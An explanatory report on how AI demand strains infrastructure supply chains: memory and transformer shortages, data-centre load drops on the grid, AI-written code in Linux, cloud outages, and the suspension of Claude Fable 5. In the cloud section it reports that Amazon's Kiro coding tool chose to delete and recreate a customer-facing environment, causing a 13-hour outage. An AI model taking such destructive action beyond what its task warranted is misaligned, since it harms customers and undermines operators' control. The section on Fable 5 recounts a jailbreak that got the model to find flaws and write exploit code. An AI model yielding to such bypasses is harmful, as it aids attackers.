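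An AI accelerator in a PLC does nothing until software loads a model onto it, so a PLC that runs only fixed rules would control a pump the same way with or without one. The risk is that the manufacturer later supplies an update that uses the accelerator, so the utility needs control over updates more than it needs a different chip. A small anomaly detector would fit in a PLC's memory, but a frontier model is far too large.

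AI tools also help design ordinary chips. The design software company Synopsys reported in 2023 that its customers had used its AI layout tool on 100 commercial designs. Layout is a fairly safe use because conventional software can check the finished drawing against the intended circuit. Micron uses generative AI to shorten design verification, in which engineers test whether a design does what its specification requires. Mistakes in verification are harder to catch. If the same model helps write both a design and its tests, the same error about the specification can appear in both, and the faulty chip will pass.

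Human engineers make such mistakes too. In 1994 Intel took a $475 million charge over Pentium processors that occasionally divided numbers incorrectly. A software update can sometimes work around a flaw in a chip but can't remove it, and every controller using that chip would have the same flaw.

For a simple controller, neither kind of AI matters much yet. Many of its chips are older than the new design tools, and years of use have exposed most of their errors. The shortage may change this, because a manufacturer that can no longer get an old chip has to replace it with a newer design with a shorter track record.

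### Transformers, turbines and sudden loss of load

Data centres and utilities also compete for heavy electrical equipment. Factories build large power transformers to order, and a US advisory council on infrastructure reported in 2024 that buyers were waiting 80 to 210 weeks for them. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply would fall 30% short of demand that year. Gas turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, expected to end 2025 with 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, roughly four years of work at its planned output of about 20 gigawatts a year.

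Data centres account for only part of this demand, since utilities are also replacing old transformers and connecting new power plants. A grid operator that loses a transformer in a storm and has no compatible spare may wait years for a replacement, regardless of who else is ordering them. Switching to older technology would not avoid this delay, because a grid without computers would still need transformers.

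Data centres can also disturb the grid. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a fault occurred on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia, and about 3,800 megawatts of load, nearly the output of four large nuclear reactors, switched to backup power (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) explains that the load consisted of data centres, which protect their servers by switching to their own supply when the voltage dips. Because so many reacted to the same dip, the region's power stations were suddenly producing more electricity than anyone was using, and voltage and frequency rose.

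*PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that load on PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C., fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts when a fault disconnected large computing sites. Operators contained the disturbance, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. But it was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history and the third in two years that PJM could measure. PJM now serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 more by 2030. If a similar fault disconnected the same proportion of 40 gigawatts, the grid would lose about 15 gigawatts at once. This estimate is crude because new sites may be more spread out and better prepared.

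It isn't clear how much of this comes from AI. PJM counts data centres without saying how many were running AI models, and its category of large computing sites includes cryptocurrency mines. In slides at a conference held by NERC (2026), which sets North American grid reliability standards, the Texas grid operator attributed each of three similar events in Texas to a single industrial site. Still, AI is the main reason PJM and others expect so much more computing load.

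In May NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after finding that many power companies lacked adequate procedures for large loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists seven actions that companies must take and explains that large drops and swings in load happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM both sent proposals to the federal energy regulator in November.

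PJM's proposal (2026) would require computing sites of 50 megawatts or more to stay connected through ordinary faults. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would generally have a year from January 2027. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. The rules are a better remedy than any change a water utility could make to its own equipment. Even a utility that runs its pumps with old relays takes power from a grid it shares with data centres, so it still needs backup generators.

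### What could protect the supply

A utility can buy spares before a product disappears. For example, Siemens is phasing out the first generation of its S7-1200 controller. According to its notice *SIMATIC S7-1200*, customers can order new units until the end of October 2027 and should be able to get spare parts until about 2036. Suppose a utility has 50 of these controllers, wants to use them until 2046, and expects 2% to fail each year. It would need ten replacements on average for the ten years after Siemens stops supplying parts. Even a small town could afford to buy about fifteen, which would make it 95% sure of having enough.

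Identical spares don't help against a design flaw, and stored electronics age, so staff have to test them periodically. Stockpiling works best before a shortage starts. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes reports of hoarding by street traders and large manufacturers, which made the memory market more volatile.

Long-term contracts for memory chips suit controller makers rather than utilities, which don't buy the chips directly. Cloud companies already use such contracts to secure supply, as the title of I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* indicates. Micron is investing in long-term DDR4 supply for car and industrial customers from its factory in Manassas, Virginia. During a shortage, contracts determine who gets the available chips but don't add to the supply, and a small controller maker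 has less to offer than a cloud company.

Governments can change that order. The US Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill certain orders first, and it covers the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The memory for a million large PLCs would use less wafer capacity than 300 of the Nvidia processors that CSIS describes, so giving PLCs priority would barely affect AI companies. But most of the factories are abroad. Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, and an American order can't compel a factory in South Korea. A priority order would also come too late for a type of chip that nobody makes any more. Priority orders are more promising for transformers and controllers that American factories assemble.

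SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, opposes heavy intervention. Its letter, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), warns against measures that distort prices or capacity decisions, and notes that memory makers already reserve some supply for critical sectors. SEMI represents companies that profit from high prices, but like the nine associations, it wants regulators to approve redesigned products faster. It gives the example of medical devices that use newer memory. Faster review would help only if it still caught design errors.

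New domestic factories take longer. Micron expected its first new Idaho plant to produce wafers in mid-2027, a second to operate by the end of 2028 and one in New York to supply chips from 2030. These are modern memory plants, and nothing obliges Micron to make DDR3 there. The 2022 CHIPS Act reserved $2 billion of its $39 billion in manufacturing incentives for mature-node chips, the kind most controllers use. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) points to the risk of future overcapacity. A subsidised factory for old chips might open just as prices collapse, and would then need support for as long as the country wanted to keep it. Memory from Chinese companies could arrive sooner, but members of the House Select Committee on China (2026) and other lawmakers object to it on security grounds.

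The US military has tried to protect a chip supply of its own. In 2004 the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency began the Trusted Foundry programme, which paid IBM to make sensitive chips in small quantities in American factories. The original contract reportedly cost about $600 million over ten years. By the mid-2010s the most advanced process that IBM offered through the programme was 32 nanometres. Intel had sold 32-nanometre chips since 2010 and had since moved two generations ahead, to 14 nanometres.

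The programme also depended on IBM's commercial plans, because military orders had never been large enough on their own to keep its chip factories open. IBM was losing money on the factories, and in 2015 it transferred them to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, agreeing to pay it $1.5 billion to take them. The Pentagon then had to arrange continued access under a foreign owner.

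A 32-nanometre process would be more than good enough for a PLC, so the programme's technical lag is no reason to reject a similar programme for infrastructure. Cost is a bigger obstacle, because a town can't pay military prices for pump controllers. Trusted Foundry also concentrated on custom logic chips and would have done little about a shortage of standard memory. A protected factory still needs outside materials, and SEMI reports that AI demand is straining supplies of the specialty chemicals and high-purity gases that all chipmakers use.

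The Pentagon's Defense Microelectronics Activity, in California, comes closer to a separate supply chain. It licenses old manufacturing processes from commercial companies and makes small batches of chips that nobody else sells. A government could do the same, at a high price per chip, for a few components that utilities can't replace in any other way, but doing it for every part of every controller would require a second chip industry.

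## Software components, updates and code written by AI

A pumping station can run on the same hardware for fifteen years, but the software around it keeps changing. For example, a vendor sells and updates the program that displays alarms in the water utility's control room, but the vendor's programmers wrote only part of the code. Much of the rest comes from volunteers and companies that have never heard of the utility.

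### From open-source library to control room

The program starts with open-source libraries, ready-made pieces of code that anyone may read, use and change. One library might compress old log files and another might encrypt messages to the pumping stations. Libraries use other libraries, so a vendor that chooses 20 of them may end up with 200. AI-written code enters when a maintainer, the person in charge of a library, accepts a contribution that somebody produced with a language model. The utility can rarely tell when this has happened, because it would need a complete list of the libraries and disclosure from every contributor who used AI.

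The vendor's own programmers write the parts specific to the product, such as the rules that rank alarms by urgency. An AI assistant may write some of these too. Vendors usually keep this code secret, so the utility has to ask whether AI wrote any of it, ideally before signing the contract.

A compiler then translates the source code into instructions that a processor can run. Compilers are also software, often open source, and a faulty one can put an error into a program whose source code is correct. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that inserted a back door (a hidden way in) into a login program and into every later copy of the compiler. Reading the source code of either program would not have revealed it. A utility has no practical way to find out how much of a compiler's code was written by AI.

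Next, the vendor signs the update with a secret digital key, and the control-room computer checks the signature before accepting it. A valid signature shows that the file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since, but not who wrote the code. An AI feature is easier to notice at this stage than AI-written code, because vendors tend to advertise new features and a hosted model needs an outside connection, which a firewall can block. But a small model inside the update might go unnoticed.

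Finally, an engineer at the utility installs the update and adapts it, perhaps with a short script that copies alarms into the maintenance system. The utility can know whether a chatbot wrote the script only if it keeps a record of chatbot use.

Once compiled, AI-written code follows fixed instructions like any other code. It doesn't connect to the model that produced it, and it would keep working if the AI company closed. The main risk to the utility is therefore that the code contains flaws. The vendor can still become dependent on the model if its programmers no longer understand the code well enough to repair it themselves.

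### How much new code AI writes

The highest figures come from large technology companies. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in 2026, up from just over a quarter in late 2024. Google's engineers approve the code before the company uses it. Microsoft put the share at 20% to 30% for some projects in April 2025, which matters to utilities because many control-room computers run Windows. Both companies sell AI programming tools, and a count of "AI-generated" code can include short completions accepted with one keystroke.

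Makers of industrial control software rarely publish figures on how much of their code AI writes. Several sell AI assistants that write PLC code, so their own programmers probably use similar tools.

Researchers can examine the code of open-source software directly. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites a study of 170,000 developers that estimated AI wrote 29% to 30% of the Python functions US contributors produced at the end of 2024. By early 2026, developers were using coding agents in nearly 30% of projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and in 76% of new projects, according to research cited by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*.

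The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is more relevant to infrastructure because many industrial devices run on it. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains its documentation, counted 706 changes labelled as AI-assisted in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total (Corbet, 2026). For the next version, 7.3, the share was about 10% of 18,533 changes (Linuxiac, *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, 2026). The labels probably miss most AI use. Jakub Kicinski, who helps run the kernel's networking code, wrote in August that a third to a half of the proposed changes for the coming release seemed to be minor AI-driven fixes and clean-ups (Linux kernel documentation, change history).

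Outsiders can't recover missing labels on AI-written code afterwards. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI tools, and several popular tools left almost none. Claude Code often signs its work, but a search for its account found only 3.3% of the changes that a combination of methods found. The researchers treat even the larger number as a minimum.

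### Defects in AI-written code

Tests have found many security flaws in code written by AI models. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution, and 45% of the answers contained a flaw. Larger and newer models did no better on security. Veracode chose tasks that invite mistakes, so the 45% figure doesn't apply to ordinary code. It also didn't give the tasks to human programmers, so the results don't show whether AI models write less secure code than people do.

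In December 2025 CodeRabbit, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code, reported that AI-assisted changes to open-source projects had about 1.7 times as many problems as changes by people alone. It studied only 470 changes and used its own tool to find the problems. Models have improved considerably since both studies, so neither figure is a good estimate for code that a vendor ships today.

The amount of code may matter as much as its quality. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Some of that drop could be harmless,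 for example if programmers now fix small mistakes before anyone else sees them. But it could also mean that fewer people understand the code well enough to repair it in ten years.

AI also finds mistakes that people made long ago. Kicinski wrote that parts of the kernel's networking code had always been prone to timing errors, especially during rare hardware faults, and that language models had made these impossible to ignore. A utility that refused all software developed with any help from AI would miss the fixes for such errors.

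### Rules on AI contributions

Most open-source projects with a policy on AI allow AI-written code. Hora and colleagues found 281 policies, mainly by searching the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged it, 14.9% forbade it, and 48.8% required contributors to disclose it. There is no common format for disclosure, so a vendor that uses 200 libraries can't simply combine their disclosures.

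A software project that bans AI-written contributions may still distribute AI-written code. Gentoo, a volunteer-run version of Linux, banned them in 2024, but the ban covers only Gentoo's own work. Gentoo still distributes the Linux kernel and thousands of other programs whose authors may use AI.

The Linux kernel's developers agreed at a meeting in late 2025 that a human must answer for every patch, and their written policy came out with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The policy asked contributors to disclose AI help by adding an "Assisted-by" label that named the model. Corbet recalled that developers wanted the name so they could find the changes a model had helped write if a court ruled against it on copyright grounds, or if it turned out to favour a particular kind of security flaw.

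Many contributors ignored the rule. Some maintainers still wanted to keep it. One wrote to the mailing list in July that the label was how he knew to review a patch as AI-written. Another developer, Vlastimil Babka, replied in an exchange quoted by Stoakes (2026) that the rule couldn't be enforced because people could deny using AI. The developers removed the model's name from the label over the summer and agreed in October to drop the label. They still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the covering message, which doesn't become part of the permanent record.

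The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires a human submitter to review all AI-generated code, certify the right to contribute it and take full responsibility for it. This works only as long as maintainers have time to check. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up the role because poor AI-written patches were taking too much time. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that other maintainers now use Meta's resources to run several frontier models on each patch. Industrial equipment that runs Linux can therefore depend on frontier AI for the quality of its operating system, even if the equipment itself contains no AI.

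### Whether origin matters if the code passes its tests

A utility that wanted software with no AI-written code would struggle to buy any. Suppose the alarm program has 200 components, each with a 2% chance of containing AI-written code. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. To bring that below 5%, the chance for each component would have to be under one in 3,900. The calculation assumes the components are independent, which isn't quite true because one maintainer may run several libraries. But 2% is very low for code written since 2024.

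Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks the origin of code doesn't matter. According to Linuxiac, he argues that developers should understand what they submit, whichever tools they use, and he compares a ban on AI to a ban on compilers. A processor runs the same instructions whoever wrote them, and careful testing applies equally to all code. But the comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks, because a compiler translates an exact description that a person has written, whereas a language model often has to guess what a vague request means.

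Testing can also miss rare flaws. If a flaw appears for one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of finding it. This is equally true of code written by people, so reviewers look hardest where they expect mistakes. They have long experience of where people make mistakes, but much less of where AI models do.

Origin matters most when many products share a source of mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran a million tests on each version. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent, because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult. Two vendors whose programmers use the same AI model have another reason to make the same mistake, which would raise β, the share of failures with a common cause, by an unknown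 amount.

A utility assessing one alarm program learns more by asking how the vendor reviews and tests its code than by asking whether AI wrote it. But a regulator responsible for a thousand utilities would find the model's name useful, which the kernel's label used to record, because one model's characteristic flaw could be in products that otherwise have nothing in common.

### One faulty file and one helpful volunteer

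Two incidents in 2024, neither caused by AI, show how widely a single software change can spread. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to computers running its Falcon software. The file made Falcon look for a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20. Because Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

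CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centres in the United States lost service. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The file was genuine, and CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved it because the checker was also faulty. Customers could postpone new versions of Falcon but not files of this kind.

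A spare control-room computer with Falcon installed would have crashed along with the main one. A PLC doesn't run Windows, so the town's pumps would have kept running under their fixed rules while the operators' screens were blank.

The other incident involved xz, a free compression library that is part of most Linux systems. One volunteer had maintained it for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send useful patches, and other accounts, which were probably fake, pressed the tired maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden back door. The back door would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on some systems through the program administrators use to log in remotely.

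Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the back door five weeks later while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. With a few more months it could have spread to servers around the world, and later to industrial products. Jia Tan needed more than two years to earn the maintainer's trust. Someone with an AI agent might earn the trust of many libraries' maintainers at once, since the agent could keep supplying useful patches to each.

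### Component lists, rebuilt programs and proofs

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product and their versions. When the news about xz broke, a utility with SBOMs for its products could have searched them for the affected versions within minutes. An SBOM doesn't reveal unpublished flaws, and it doesn't normally record who or what wrote a component. An AI-BOM, which Thapa and colleagues recommend alongside controls on updates, covers the models and data in a product. It would list a language model included in the alarm program, but it wouldn't show whether one had written the program's code.

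Vendors pay to produce these lists, and utilities pay for someone to read them. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM, but only for the components they use directly, which might be 20 of our 200. Manufacturers won't have to publish it, so a utility should ask for a full list in its contract.

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets exactly the same file. If an independent laboratory's copy differs from the vendor's, someone may have tampered with the vendor's copy. This comparison could have exposed the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, in which intruders altered a network management product while the company was compiling it, and about 18,000 customers downloaded the signed result. The method can't find a flaw that is already in the source code. It could have missed the xz back door,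 because Jia Tan had put a crucial part into the source package that distributors downloaded, and rebuilding from that package would have reproduced it. Comparing the package with the project's public code would have shown the difference.

Volunteers and Linux distributors do most of this work for open-source software. A vendor of closed-source software would have to give a laboratory access to its code and pay for the comparison, and few utilities are large enough to demand this.

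Formal verification is the most thorough check. Engineers write down what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a very small operating system kernel. Its developers finished the first proof in 2009, for about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. The method takes far less work for PLC programs, which are short. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has built a free tool for verifying them.

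A proof that a program meets its specification also makes it much less important who or what wrote the program. An AI model can write both the program and the proof, and a small, well-tested proof checker will reject the proof if any step is wrong. People still have to get the specification right. If it requires the pump to stop when the sensor reads four metres, a sensor stuck at three can let the tank overflow even though the proof is valid. The vendor has to pay for the proof and for redoing part of it whenever the program changes, so the method suits a controller with fixed rules much better than a control-room display that gains features every year.

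### Holding back updates

A utility can also freeze its software by installing one tested version and refusing all later ones. This keeps out new AI features, new AI-written code and new mistakes, without anyone having to detect them. It also leaves every old flaw in place, and attackers learn about those flaws from the updates that other customers install. Freezing is cheap at first, but later the utility has to pay for stronger isolation, and eventually for someone who still understands the old version.

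Waiting a day to install updates would have avoided the CrowdStrike crash, if customers had been able to hold back the file, and waiting six weeks would have avoided the xz back door. But six weeks is a long time to leave a serious flaw open, particularly now that AI helps attackers exploit flaws sooner. A utility could delay new features but install urgent security fixes after a short test on a spare machine. That requires vendors to ship the two separately, and many don't.

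Delaying an update also works only if other people install it first. If every utility waited six weeks, faults that appear only in waterworks would take six weeks longer to surface.

### A Linux kernel that lasts ten years

The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP) comes closest to a working slow track for software. Siemens, Toshiba, Renesas and other companies from railways, electric power and factory automation set it up in 2016 under the Linux Foundation. Before then, device makers often maintained private copies of Linux, a practice that Civil Infrastructure Platform (2026) describes as expensive and insecure.

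Ordinary long-term versions of the kernel receive fixes for four to six years, while power stations and railways last 20 to 50, as Nobuhiro Iwamatsu of Toshiba explains in *A Decade of Stability*. Every two years CIP's members choose a version and promise to support it for at least ten years. They now maintain five, from Linux 4.4, supported until 2027, to 6.12, supported until 2035. The group watches for newly published flaws, adapts fixes to the older versions and tests them on real hardware. It generally leaves out new features but accepts some support for new chips, which helps controller makers replace discontinued parts.

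CIP's testing can catch a fix that breaks an old device, and its reviewers have checked tens of thousands of patches. But once the wider Linux community stops supporting a version, CIP covers only certain processors and the configurations its members submit. It doesn't check a vendor's own application or most of the libraries in it. Member companies pay for the shared work, and device makers pay to test each update on their own products. A plant that runs for 30 years would still need at least three CIP kernels, one after another.

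CIP slows change, but it doesn't keep AI-written code out. Its policy is to get fixes accepted into the main Linux kernel before bringing them into older versions, so it draws on the same developers as everyone else. LWN, a news site about Linux development, reported in 2025 that the standard long-term version of Linux 5.10 had taken in more than 31,000 changes since its release in December 2020. That is more than 6,000 a year. If one fix in ten were AI-assisted, matching the labelled share in Linux 7.3, more than 600 AI-assisted changes a year would enter a kernel that predates ChatGPT. The number should fall as a version ages and receives fewer fixes. CIP is also setting up AI-supported patch review, partly to cope with the growing number of patches.

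To maintain an independent version, CIP's members would have to write every fix themselves, which would take a far larger staff. In ten years, the group has adapted about 100 fixes for the standard long-term kernels, a tiny fraction of the changes that version 5.10 alone received. The engineers would also have to find flaws without the AI tools that attackers use.

Using smaller programs is a more realistic way to reduce the number of fixes needed. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code, most of them for hardware that any given device lacks, while the seL4 microkernel has around ten thousand. A controller that only compares a water level with a set point could run on something as small as seL4, or without an operating system. The control-room computer needs screens, a database and network connections, so its software can't be reduced nearly as far.

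## Cloud services and hosted AI models

A utility can refuse updates to software on its own computers, but it has much less choice about software in the cloud, which runs on computers that a company such as Amazon rents out over the internet. The cloud provider or the software vendor decides when that software changes, and either can interrupt the service by accident or withdraw it on purpose.

### What runs in the cloud

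Utilities mostly use clouds for office work and planning. A town's waterworks might keep its demand forecasts, maintenance records and security monitoring in a cloud. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states, has used a commercial cloud for planning studies that need many computers for a few hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* lists predictive grid maintenance and energy management among the energy sector's uses of AI, and both suit a cloud because they work on stored data. Some dispatch decisions also depend on cloud services. For example, owners of large batteries often use hosted software to decide when to charge and when to sell.

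Identity services, which check passwords and permissions, often run in the cloud too. If one fails, engineers may be unable to log in to systems that are still working.

Control loops seldom run in the cloud, because a protective relay has to cut off a faulty power line within a fraction of a second and a PLC has to keep working when its connection drops. Large grid operators also keep their main control systems on their own premises. Small utilities are more likely to rent a hosted SCADA system, because they have few staff to run their own. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), most water systems that serve major data centre clusters have minimal IT staff and rely on single-vendor cloud platforms.

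Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon received 29% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. All three also build or host frontier AI. Google makes Gemini, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Let's Get Spatial's *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown* quotes a CNBC report that Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, while Anthropic pledged $100 billion for Amazon's cloud infrastructure. A utility that stores its maintenance records with any of the three therefore shares a supplier with frontier AI.

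### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lost its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia, its most popular region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the internet's address directory. One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate groups of data centres and publish the latest list, so that publishing continues if one copy fails.

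That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It checked at the start that its list was newer than the published one, but before it finished, another Enactor published a much newer list. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer list with its old one. The other Enactor was deleting out-of-date lists, and it deleted the old list while it was in use. This left DynamoDB's regional address blank at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and none of the three Enactors could repair it.

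Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but the failure had already spread to the system that starts new virtual servers. That system uses DynamoDB to keep track of the physical machines that host them. It had lost its records of many machines, and when the database came back, it tried to register them all again. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, and its engineers did not get the system working until 5:28 am.

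New servers then started without proper network connections because the settings they needed were stuck in a backlog. AWS also has load balancers, which spread traffic across many servers, and an automatic checker that removes faulty ones. The checker began to mark healthy equipment as faulty and take it out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 am. The main disruption ended at 2:20 pm, about fourteen and a half hours after it began, though some customers' data warehouses stayed down until the next morning.

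The outage largely affected the control plane, the part of a cloud that configures and directs the rest. Servers that were already running kept working normally throughout. A waterworks that ran its own forecasting program on an always-on server might have noticed nothing, but if it relied on a vendor that started a new server for each forecast, it would have received no forecast.

The outage disrupted British banks in the Lloyds group, the website of the UK tax authority and the messaging service Signal, among many others. Most recovered the same day. There were no prominent reports of power or water failures. But customers of Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre service, had trouble handling calls for more than 13 hours, and some callers heard busy tones or silence. A water utility using the service might have missed reports of a burst main even if its pumps kept running.

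Some effects reached customers who had nothing in Virginia. For about an hour and a half, users of Amazon's Redshift data warehouse in every region couldn't run queries with one common type of login, because a defect made Redshift call a service in Virginia. Suppose a hospital in Ireland keeps its bed records in Redshift in Dublin, and an Ohio waterworks buys forecasts from a small company that uses DynamoDB in Virginia. Their only common vendor is Amazon, which the waterworks may not know it uses, yet both would have had trouble that night. A utility can ask its vendors which regions and login services their products need, but a vendor that used Redshift probably wouldn't have known about the defect.

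### Whether an AI tool has caused a cloud outage

AWS blames the October outage on a timing error in its automation and mentions no AI tool. A much smaller outage two months later did involve one. According to a Financial Times report described by The Decoder and based on four people familiar with the matter, AWS engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, change a system used by customers. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

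Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved in the outage but calls this a coincidence. It told CRN that misconfigured access controls caused the outage and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

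Both accounts can be true. Someone gave the tool too much authority, and the tool then tried to fix a problem by deleting a system that customers were using. A human engineer with the same permissions could have done the same, but might have hesitated first.

The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A later Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reported Amazon's statement that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Some Amazon engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, so AI tools may be only part of the cause.

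No one has publicly traced a large cloud outage to an AI tool, but outsiders might not hear about smaller ones. AWS promises a public account only when a problem broadly and significantly affects customers, and the details about Kiro came from a leak.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In an outage, the provider wants to restore the service as much as its customers do, but this isn't true when a government orders it to stop. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence.

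The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An American waterworks lost access along with a Chinese one. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

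The government gave more than one reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or bypass its safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security (*Scoop*, 2026). That company was Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

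Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials believed the technique unlocked the model's full cyber abilities and that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

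Access came back in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described these organisations as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). About 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier in the month. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic could re-enable it there.

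Fable 5 also came back slightly changed. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding work. When the classifier blocks a request, users are told, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A vendor that had tested its software with Fable 5 might now get some answers from a model it hadn't tested.

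The withdrawal probably did little harm to infrastructure. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for a careful utility to depend on it, and neither Anthropic nor the government reported any failure of power, water or hospital services. Axios did report that the loss of the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. If the same order had covered a model that thousands of utilities had used for two years, those utilities would have had no time to prepare.

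Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in July that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, S&P Global reported. The government could therefore withdraw a model from grid operators without the consent of the Energy Department, which leads federal work on power grid security.

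The legal basis for applying export controls to hosted AI models is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the model itself, and that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. A company sued over the controls on 23 June, but the government withdrew them a week later.

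### How separate the alternatives are

The outage and the withdrawal both led customers to look for alternatives. Most of these separate only some of the things that could fail.

| Alternative | Hardware | Updates | Staff | Control plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected government region | Separate machines, similar designs | Largely the provider's usual software, checked before entry | Security-cleared | Separate |
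| Sovereign cloud | Separate machines, similar designs | Usually from the American company | Local | Separate |
| Open-weight model on the utility's computers | The utility's own, often with chips from AI suppliers | The utility decides | The utility's own, or a contractor's | Local |
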